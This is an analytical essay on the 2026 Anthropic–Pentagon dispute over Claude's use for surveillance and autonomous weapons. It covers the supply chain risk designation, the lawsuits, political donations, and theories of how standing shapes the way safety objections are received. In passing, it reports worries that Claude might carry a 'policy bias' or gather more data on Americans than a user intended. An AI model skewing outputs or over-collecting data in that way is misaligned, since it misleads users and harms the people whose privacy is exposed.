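# How AI developers' political standing affects the way governments treat their safety objections

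## The question and the 2026 dispute that raised it

AI developers sometimes raise safety objections with governments. A company may refuse to let an army use its model for a particular purpose, warn officials that a new model has dangerous abilities, or ask that development slow down. Officials then have to decide how much to trust the company and how to respond. Their decision might depend on the content of the objection and the evidence for it, but it might also depend on whether the people in power like the company.

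In early 2026, a dispute in the United States made this a practical question. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI model Claude, refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In response, the Department of War (called the Department of Defense until September 2025, and still known as the Pentagon) declared the company a supply chain risk. According to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), an update for government contractors from the law firm Mayer Brown, no American company had ever received that label. President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic went to court, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions. The government replied that it could not rely on a supplier that wanted a say in how the military uses its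 product. One federal court has since sided with Anthropic and another with the government.

There is little comparable evidence from other countries or about other companies. General claims about how governments treat AI developers therefore rely on evidence from one administration and, mostly, one firm.

### Terms

A *safety objection* is a developer's refusal of a use, warning about a model or call for delay on safety grounds. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude would make mistakes, which is a safety argument in the ordinary sense. Its objection to mass surveillance relied more on civil liberties. Both count as safety objections because the company told the Pentagon that Claude was not safe for either use, and because a definition limited to engineering arguments would leave out half of what the two sides fought about.

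*Political positioning* is anything a company does that places it politically: donations, lobbying, hires, praise, public criticism, and support for or opposition to laws. *Standing* is how favorably an administration views the company, whatever the cause. A company controls its positioning, but that doesn't reliably determine its standing, which is up to the administration. A company can flatter a president without gaining favor, or lose favor for reasons unrelated to party politics, such as late delivery or a breach of confidence. A harsh response to an unpopular company therefore does not by itself show that politics was the cause.

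*Fair treatment* means that a government responds the same way to the same objection on the same evidence, whoever makes it, and that it gives its reasons and a chance to answer. It does not have to agree. A department that rejects every vendor's usage limits has treated the vendors fairly if it explains why and hears them out, even if it is badly wrong about the danger. Granting one company the limits for which it punished another would be unfair, unless the department can point to a relevant difference between them.

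### Believing an objection and acting on it

An official who receives a safety objection must decide whether to believe it, for example whether the model really is too unreliable for the job, and then what to do about it. These two decisions are easy to confuse. An official may fully accept a warning and still override it because a war is on, because another supplier will take the risk, or because giving way would let a private company set policy. An official who privately thinks a warning is overblown may still act on it if caution has few drawbacks.

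On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and other officials to discuss the company's refusal. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies on Heck's description of the meeting. The government did not contest that description. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He also said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe, insecure or vulnerable to compromise. He then gave the company three days to accept his terms.

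"Understandable" is weaker than "correct" and may have been only a courtesy. But if Hegseth had thought the objection false, the natural reply would have been that Claude was good enough for the work, or that the Pentagon had tested it and found no problem. Instead, he talked about rival vendors and veto power, which are reasons not to act on an objection even if it is entirely true.

Anthropic made a factual claim, that current AI systems are too unreliable or dangerous for certain uses, and a claim about authority, that the contract should therefore prohibit those uses rather than leave them to the department's discretion. An official can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, and that seems to be roughly where the Pentagon stood. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, observed that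 the Pentagon had publicly said it did not intend to cross either line. The remaining dispute was over whether the contract would bind the Pentagon to that assurance or Anthropic would have to take it on trust.

To get a hearing, a developer that officials do not believe needs better evidence or a better reputation. More test results will not help if officials already believe the developer and overrule it anyway.

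### What the government can do to a supplier

The Pentagon's mildest response to Anthropic's unwelcome terms would have been to let the contract lapse and buy from another company. Nobody in the dispute contested its right to do so. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called the choice of contractors the department's prerogative, and Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, agreed that the department could select whatever AI vendor it liked. As the R Street Institute pointed out, the Pentagon already had an agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI and Google were close to running their models on classified systems.

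A supply chain risk designation goes much further. It is a finding that a supplier might sabotage or subvert sensitive systems, and it bars the supplier from certain government work. Two statutes provide for this designation, and the Pentagon used both.

The older is 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Congress created the power in 2010, out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It defined the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. National security systems include computer systems used in intelligence work, military command and weapons. In 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements." Before excluding a supplier,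 the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. Department regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Section 3252 is narrow. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read it, the secretary cannot use it to keep a company out of other agencies, or to make defense contractors drop the company in business unrelated to the sensitive systems. Under the section's official text, the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, the head of the agency may also limit disclosure of the basis for an exclusion, which fits poorly with the idea of stated reasons.

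The newer statute is 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas summarized it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The head of any executive agency can use it, and the threat may come from "any person," where § 3252 has "an adversary." Its list of dangerous acts is also looser, because it covers anyone who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it decides, but it may postpone both if its head finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. A supplier has 60 days to challenge the exclusion and can do so only in the D.C. Circuit.

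Much of the later litigation concerned these differences in wording. A company that openly insists on a contract term does not easily fit the description of an "adversary" who "maliciously" introduces a fault. It is harder to say whether such a company is a "person" who may "manipulate" a product.

The remaining tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to serve national defense. Hegseth raised it as a way to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called this threat and the threat of a risk designation "inherently contradictory," since the designation treats the company as a danger and the Act treats its product as indispensable. The contradiction is perhaps less complete than he suggested, because an official who thinks a product vital and its maker difficult may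 be tempted to use compulsion. It is much harder to believe that a company is likely to sabotage its software and also propose forcing it to keep supplying that software. The two threats make reasonable sense together as bargaining tactics, since each made refusal more damaging for Anthropic, but they are hard to reconcile as evidence of what officials believed about the risk.

### How the dispute unfolded

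American intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two red lines in the dispute. These prohibitions were only contract terms, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see the military's prompts. Despite the prohibitions, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

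In the fall of 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the military, its contractors and its subcontractors use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but not the two red lines.

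Anthropic's reasons for them differed. Its objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability. Amodei described these as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and select and engage targets themselves. He wrote that partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, were vital to the defense of democracy, and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he argued that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians, and that the necessary guardrails do not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

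A better model would only have strengthened the objection to surveillance. Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind. Government agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a powerful model can automatically combine many of them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, on an enormous scale. If this is legal, the "all lawful uses" clause would have allowed the surveillance that worried Anthropic. The company also privately raised a more technical concern with the Pentagon, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the person using it had intended.

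One red line would have applied until the systems were dependable and had proper oversight, and the other until Congress changed the law.

Between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026, Amodei argued all this by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, and the two exchanged draft contract language. On January 15 Amodei explained the proposed limits at length. He wrote that they came from an understanding of how these models behave and fail, and that he was "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running its operations. More than once he offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong vendor. The emails became public in the litigation at the end of June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, a report for the technology site The Next Web, took them to show that the dispute had always been over who decides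 how the US military uses the most advanced AI, not over access to Claude.

Meanwhile, both sides were making their case in public. On January 9, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that required "any lawful use" wording in every department contract for AI services. On paper, the demand applied to all vendors, so any unequal treatment of Anthropic lay in how the government responded to its refusal. That same month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject again in a February 12 interview with *The New York Times*. News stories described the two positions, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, and reported Hegseth's remark that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars." In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise."

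At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept the clause. If it did not, he said, the department would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and prevent it from partnering with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. The alternative was to invoke the Defense Production Act.

Amodei publicly refused the request on February 26, in the statement that set out the reasons above. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to it, but would help with a smooth transition if the Department of War chose another provider. He granted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. He also listed the company's services to national security, including giving up several hundred million dollars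 in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" would never dictate how the military fights. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, allowed a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct any commercial activity with it, a ban that § 3252 does not contain. Anthropic itself was to keep serving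 the Pentagon for up to six months.

The under secretary was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted, according to a report by the news site Axios cited by the R Street Institute. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the deal would have let the government collect and analyze Americans' location data, web browsing and financial information. If that anonymous account is right, the under secretary was asking for something very close to what Anthropic had refused. That evening OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

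Civilian agencies moved within hours. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed their internal messages. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service and declared that it stood with the president. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that his agency was ending all use of it, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. During the following week the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Homeland Security cut or suspended access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Many of the agencies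 cited the president's directive as their reason. Whether Claude could safely steer a weapon had little to do with the decision at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises mortgage lenders.

The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated March 2, arguing that Anthropic's behavior during the talks had made it untrustworthy. Hegseth made his determination on March 3. On March 4 Anthropic received notices under both statutes. That morning Michael also sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic had already sued by the time it received the § 4713 determination itself, which arrived on March 19 according to its brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026).

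In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, his statement of March 5, Amodei (2026) interpreted the § 3252 letter as much narrower than the posts. He took it to apply to Claude only as a direct part of contracts with the department, which left contractors free to use the model for everything else. He also apologized for the tone of an internal memo about the dispute, which had leaked the day before. The Pentagon described the issue as one of principle and said the military would not allow a vendor to "insert itself into the chain of command," according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, an Associated Press report by O'Brien and Toropin (2026).

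Criticism of the designation crossed party lines. O'Brien and Toropin quoted Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, who called it a dangerous misuse of a tool meant for use against foreign adversaries, and Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, who called it "massive overreach." Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look to other providers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and the company feared that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But by Anthropic's count, more than a million consumers a day signed up for Claude that week.

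On March 9 Anthropic filed two lawsuits because two statutes were involved. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, notes that a company notified of an exclusion under the 2018 act can petition the D.C. Circuit for review, and Anthropic did so. It challenged the § 3252 designation, the president's directive and Hegseth's post in the federal district court in Northern California. It alleged there that the government had denied it due process, that the president had exceeded his powers, that the agencies had broken the rules for administrative action and that the whole campaign was retaliation, which in US constitutional law means official punishment that would not have happened without the target's protected speech. *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (Allyn, 2026), an NPR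 report, says Pentagon officials denied that the fight was over weapons or surveillance, since every use would be lawful, and said that private companies cannot dictate how the government uses technology in war.

On March 26 the California court temporarily blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to change vendors lawfully. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 exclusion during its review (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and found unconstitutional retaliation. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit "found the opposite" and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by the technology trade association CCIA. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full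 D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the court would probably agree.

### Three explanations

By the end of February 2026, Anthropic was a known supporter of AI regulation, had criticized the Pentagon's position in the press, and had refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. All of this came before the punishment, so we cannot tell from the order of events which of these caused it. There are three competing explanations, and they have quite different implications for what other developers should do.

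One explanation is that political standing decides the outcome. Officials treat an objection from a friend differently than one from a critic, and on this view Anthropic fared badly because it was out of favor. Amodei said something like this in the leaked memo. If he was right, a company the White House favored could ask for the same two limits and get them, and a developer that cares about safety has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever is in office.

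Another view is that independence matters most, meaning visible freedom from obligation to a party or administration. A company shows it by acting in ways that could hurt its own interests. On this view, officials discount warnings from a firm that always says what suits it or them. They take a warning more seriously when the firm has given up money or favor for its position and has also spent years earning trust through ordinary cooperation. Courting an administration would therefore weaken a later warning. However, Anthropic had shown a fair amount of both independence and cooperation by February 2026, and the Pentagon designated it anyway. Someone who holds the view can reply that Hegseth found the concerns "understandable," and that the problem was what he did next.

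The government says it acted because of Anthropic's conduct, not its politics. By its account, the company insisted on terms that would constrain the military beyond what the law requires and took a private negotiation to the press, until the department could no longer depend on it. The government says it would have treated any other supplier that behaved this way the same, even one with close ties to the administration.

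## The view that standing with an administration decides how an objection is received

On February 27, 2026, within hours of the president's order against Anthropic, Dario Amodei gave his own explanation of it in a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees. The technology news site The Information published the memo on March 4. *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, quotes the main passage. Amodei wrote that "the real reasons" the Pentagon and the administration "do not like us" were that Anthropic had not donated to Trump, while "OpenAI/Greg" (Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president) had "donated a lot." Anthropic also had not given Trump "dictator-style praise," he wrote, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had. Amodei added that Anthropic had supported AI regulation, had told the truth about issues such as job losses,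 and had "actually held our red lines with integrity."

These grievances are of different kinds: donations and praise are favors to a president, support for regulation is a policy disagreement, and holding the red lines is the refusal itself, which the government also gives as its reason. So even at his angriest, Amodei did not claim that donations and praise explained everything.

The view is easiest to defend as a claim about how severe the government's response is, since any vendor that refused the "all lawful uses" clause might have lost its contract. On this view, a vendor in favor with the administration would have lost only the contract, while Anthropic also faced the president's order to every agency and the supply chain risk designation.

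### The political record

Amodei was right that people at OpenAI had given heavily, though they gave their own money, not the company's. ABC News' *OpenAI's Altman will donate $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund* reported in December 2024 that Altman planned a personal gift of that amount. Meta gave the same amount that week. A much larger gift went to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited money for political advertising). Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) put Brockman's contribution at $25 million, about a quarter of what the group raised in the second half of 2025. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, attributes the gift to Brockman and his wife Anna together.

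At a White House dinner on September 4, 2025, Altman thanked Trump "for being such a pro-business, pro-innovation president" and told him that America's lead would not be happening without him. Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025) quotes similar praise from Bill Gates and Apple's Tim Cook, so Altman's remarks were not unusual at the dinner. But his stance toward Trump had changed more than that of some other guests. The Irish Times' *Big Tech bosses court favour with Trumps at White House dinner* (2025) reports that he had criticized Trump in the past and had spent that year building ties with the administration, partly by demonstrating OpenAI's technology to White House staff.

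On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, an advocacy group led by strategists from both parties. The group wants transparency rules for the most powerful models and tighter export controls on AI chips. It opposes a federal law overriding state AI laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. One week later, its Democratic arm spent $450,000 supporting Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who favors AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). A super PAC backed by AI billionaires had already spent $1.1 million attacking him.

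In July Anthropic gave the group another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) then said that neither donation could be used to influence an election. Even if that is true of the accounting, an official following the news in February would have seen an Anthropic-backed group helping a Democrat eight days before the deadline. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, that Amodei himself gave $1 million in 2026 to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards.

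Anthropic has recruited former officials from both the Biden and first Trump administrations. The Daily Beast listed three officials from Joe Biden's White House with roles at the company: Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council; Elizabeth Kelly, who worked at the National Economic Council; and Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, who became an outside adviser. On February 13, the day after the Public First donation, Anthropic (2026) announced that Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, had joined its board. Its national security advisory council includes Patrick Shanahan, once Trump's acting defense secretary, and the former Democratic senator Jon Tester, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*.

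Anthropic also spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, while OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The lobbying firm Mehlman Consulting reported that the outside firms Anthropic hired that year included Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump. Ballard's revenue had risen more than 350% in 2025, to $88 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). That growth suggests many clients thought such ties were worth paying for.

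The contrast in the memo is real but narrower than it sounds. Anthropic did not give to the president or flatter him, but it worked hard to get a hearing from his party. The Pentagon had been asking for the "all lawful uses" clause since the fall of 2025, so Anthropic's February donation cannot have prompted the demand. At most, the donation affected how officials reacted when the company refused.

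### Why standing might matter

The simplest reason is access, since an objection has to reach someone with the power to act on it before the decision is final. In the essay *Support Your Local Collaborator* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that when a damaging draft order starts to circulate in Trump's Washington, the people it would hurt write letters, phone Congress, and call the one lobbyist who once had dinner with the president.

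Anthropic had access to the Pentagon, since Amodei had been emailing the under secretary for months and had met Hegseth in person. But it may have lacked a friend close to the president, and its investors seem to have thought so. In the days after the order, some of them sought a solution through their own contacts in the administration, according to a Reuters report cited by The Decoder.

Officials can also use a company's loyalty to judge its motive for objecting. They can't see the motive directly, but they know whether the company usually objects. If a known supporter opposes a plan, something is most likely wrong with the plan. Officials learn very little from a known opponent's objection, because the opponent would probably have complained anyway. Alexander thinks opposition from the wrong people can even backfire, because officials take it as proof that they were right.

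Emil Michael, the under secretary, expressed this kind of suspicion on a podcast on March 6. *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026), a column for the news site Semafor, quotes his remarks. He said he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with Claude, because the model might have a "policy bias" that came from the company's "constitution, their culture, their people." The constitution describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Michael had come to distrust the output of the company's software as well as its contract terms. But he was defending a designation already in force, and he complained about policy preferences rather than party. A company with the same preferences and generous Republican donors might have worried him just as much.

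Officials also have their own careers to consider. In *The Devil You Know*, an essay on AI politics that predates the dispute, Leicht asks why David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, attacked AI safety advocates so often when other critics of the industry were far more hostile to technology. Part of Leicht's answer is that attacking them was politically safe, because there were "no AI safety senators" in the Republican Party to take offense, whereas dismissing worries about jobs or children's mental health would have started a fight with powerful Republicans. The same reasoning applies to helping a disliked company. An official who had made peace with Anthropic after the president called it "radical left" would have had to justify it, and few people in his party would have thanked him.

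Events in early March partly fit this account. Albergotti reported, citing people involved in the discussions, that the White House had been trying to calm things down until the leaked memo infuriated officials and encouraged them to carry out the designation. On the morning of March 4, Michael had told Amodei in writing that they were very close to a deal. After Amodei's statement the next day, Michael posted on X that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic, according to a Fortune report, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026). However, Hegseth had signed his determination on March 3, the day before the memo leaked, so the leak cannot explain why he decided to designate the company, though it may well have ended the talks.

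Finally, a company that is out of favor has rivals and critics who readily attribute motives to it. On March 1, two days after the president's order, Sacks endorsed a resurfaced 2024 video in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticized Biden's AI policy, and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to the conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). It was accurate about the hires but left out Liddell. Andreessen also had money at stake, since his firm gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports pro-AI candidates.

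Amodei accused Altman of doing something similar by undercutting public support for Anthropic so that the administration could punish it more easily. The evidence for that is weaker. OpenAI did sign its own agreement with the Pentagon the same evening. But its head of US national security policy, Connie LaRossa, said at a conference that OpenAI was working to get the designation removed, and a trade association it belongs to wrote to the Pentagon to express concern.

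### The case for staying on working terms

If standing matters this much, people who worry about AI have a reason to stay on working terms with whoever governs, including politicians they dislike. Alexander makes a version of this argument from campaigns he has watched from the edges, mostly in medicine and AI. He imagines an official who wants to ban aluminum because it is "woke." Condemnation from every Democrat in Congress would only encourage the official. An objection sometimes works if it comes from a Republican who has supported Trump until now, has a reputation for loyalty, and decides to use that reputation on this one issue. Alexander's real example is a flu vaccine that the Food and Drug Administration refused to review, then agreed to review after what he assumes was a concerted campaign.

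Alexander asks his readers to stop making things harder for people who already have influence with the administration, not to become Trump supporters themselves. If someone at a conservative think tank is quietly blocking bad ideas, he argues, liberals should not demand that this person denounce the president, because doing so would end the person's influence. He thinks a policy paper meant for officials should treat them as reasonable people who might do good things for good reasons, even if that is optimistic, but should not lie. He also thinks a movement should keep its conservative members so that it has someone to send when conservatives are in power.

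This is one participant's impression, and some of the reversals he credits to loyal insiders may have had other causes. It is also about individuals, and a think-tank analyst who asks for a policy change has little to gain from it personally. Anthropic was asking to keep a term in its own contract, and even a well-liked company in its position might have seemed to want power over its customer.

Leicht argues for a bargain, which is not quite the same as good relations. He addresses both AI safety advocates and the "tech right," the technologists and investors allied with Trump. He wants safety advocates to accept federal preemption of state AI laws in return for federal safety rules on the most advanced models. He thinks both sides are tempted to keep fighting and risk having to deal with whoever holds power next.

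He tells the tech right that it is weaker than it looks. It brings the president expertise and business ties but very few voters, so it gets its way mainly on subjects most of the public ignores. Once AI starts to affect jobs and electricity bills, other Republicans will push back, and by 2028 the party may see its tech allies as a liability.

Leicht warns safety advocates against simply waiting for the tech right to be replaced, because its likely successors are populists who understand the technology less well. He also thinks that the tech right's presence keeps Republicans divided over AI, which gives outsiders room to maneuver. He advises safety advocates to look for narrow deals and not to overreact to insults on social media. He asks the tech right for restraint too, admitting that he can't reasonably ask one side to stop while the other keeps attacking.

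Leicht's essay only partly supports the memo. It helps explain why safety advocates made convenient targets, but it also says that the tech right's campaign money matters less at the margin than many people think, which counts against a theory that begins with donations. Anthropic was also less of a holdout than its reputation suggests, because the group it funded opposed preemption only in the absence of stronger federal safeguards. That position leaves room for roughly the trade Leicht proposed.

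Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Leicht counts among the tech right's friends, had made a related case soon after the 2024 election in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*. He argued that Republicans could take major AI risks seriously if safety advocates stopped tying the subject to progressive causes and formed "narrow and tactical alliances on specific issues." Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon looked much like such an alliance. The company had relaxed its usual rules for the military, supported export controls, and kept only two prohibitions. Advocates of cooperation have to explain why that was not enough. They can point to Anthropic's Biden hires and its lack of warmth toward Trump, or they can concede that cooperation protects a company only until it refuses something the government badly wants.

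### Objections

Courting an administration's favor may mean giving up the freedom to object, and Alexander's own account supports this worry. He describes loyal insiders as a limited resource. Over the years, many reached their limit, criticized Trump publicly, and permanently lost the reputation that had made officials listen to them. He says their replacements got their jobs by never disagreeing with anything. If he is right, goodwill allows only a few objections, anyone who has it will be tempted to save it, and a company could protect its influence for years without ever using it.

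A company that is close to an administration can also lose the trust of its own staff. Besides the gift to MAGA Inc., the Brockmans had given $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, which had announced another $25 million from them for 2026. OpenAI employees criticized the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman told them in June 2026 that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more. OpenAI had just said that no outside political group spoke for it. The next month, some of its employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC.

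Supporters of cooperation can answer that a developer can stay on working terms with an administration without donating to it. Alexander mostly recommends tact. He also addresses the charge that anyone who improves a bad government's policies is a collaborator who helps keep it in power. He thinks voters notice so little of what governments do that rescuing a vaccine would save many lives and change almost no votes. He considers it a serious question whether taking part is wrong in itself, but thinks outsiders should leave that question to the person who has to decide.

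Another objection is that standing disappears when power changes hands. MAGA Inc.'s donors got few wins in the 2026 midterms. *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, a campaign-finance tracker from PaidForPolitics, reports that only 1% of the $41.3 million the group put into general-election races with a declared result by late November backed the winner. The group had spent $30.1 million against James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, who won. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reports that Altman, who had said in June that he would not donate to the midterms, admitted in October that the AI industry's political spending had failed.

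But lost Senate races are a poor measure of what the Brockmans' gift bought. If it bought anything, it bought the goodwill of a president who remains in office until January 2029 and whose appointees run the Pentagon. The objection is stronger for Congress, which would have to pass any lasting safety law, and for the next president. Alexander proposes keeping friends in both parties and having each group lobby when its own party governs. This is easier for a movement than for a company, because officials can meet a movement's conservative wing separately but judge a company as a whole. Sacks, for example, made his point about Anthropic by citing just three of its hires.

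The memo is also weak evidence. Amodei wrote it while running the company that had just been punished, was angry at a competitor, and had no direct knowledge of what officials were thinking. On March 5 he apologized for its tone. He wrote that he had composed the memo within a few hours of the president's post, Hegseth's post and the OpenAI announcement, on "a difficult day for the company," and that it was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views." He did not say which parts were wrong. The apology is hardly better evidence of what he believed, because it was addressed to an administration he still hoped to negotiate with.

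Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had been on Anthropic's side. Amodei had called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its supporters "Twitter morons," but Nolan pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters backing Anthropic's red lines. A person briefed on the investors' talks told Reuters that Anthropic had "an ego and diplomacy problem." Albergotti, who admired Amodei's ability to learn, saw little need for a memo that was bound to leak. Altman responded indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

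Amodei did have direct knowledge of one offer made near the end of the talks. He told his staff that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data." He found this suspicious because the phrase covered exactly the kind of surveillance the company feared most. If his account is accurate, officials who supposedly disliked Anthropic were still prepared to sign a contract with it, and the talks failed over what the contract would allow. Dislike might explain how harshly the government acted afterwards, but not why the two sides failed to reach a deal.

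## The view that independence and earlier trust-building make an objection credible

A developer that wins an administration's favor may lose the other party's trust, and the officials it courted may doubt it too. A developer known as an opponent faces such doubts from the start. The rival view is that a company should avoid both reputations well before any crisis, and have a record that officials of either party can check when it has to refuse something.

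### The case against taking sides

Leicht's *The Real Sycophancy Problem* describes how organizations working on AI policy reacted to Trump's reelection. Many had tailored their message to the Biden administration. They now thought very advanced AI might arrive during Trump's term, so they hurried to present their proposals as ways to beat China or secure American leadership. Leicht thinks this often backfired, because political operatives can recognize a sudden conversion. Operatives who might once have seen such an organization as a fairly neutral expert with interesting things to say now saw it as a political actor, and often a clumsy one.

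An organization that stays out of party politics can keep a reputation for what Leicht calls "qualified and non-political input." He thinks this reputation helps most when an outside event has alerted officials to a danger. It also survives elections better than an alliance with one party. Republicans will believe a new ally is sincere only if the alliance hurts its standing with Democrats, who may undo whatever it achieved when they return to power, much as Trump undid most of Biden's executive actions on AI.

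Leicht calls independence "worse than being on the political inside," though much better than being squarely outside. He argues that many of these organizations can't get inside convincingly and will lose credibility by trying. A company that could do so might still be better off inside.

That essay is mostly about policy organizations. Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself*, written before the dispute with the Pentagon became public, applies the argument to an AI company. He thinks a leading developer is one of the few actors that can credibly identify a "warning shot," meaning a small disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger. Someone has to explain what could have happened and, after a cyberattack or biological attack, trace it to AI. Developers can see how people use their models, and they have a commercial reason not to raise false alarms about their own products. Their word will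 matter even more if they keep their most capable models for internal use, where outsiders can't examine them.

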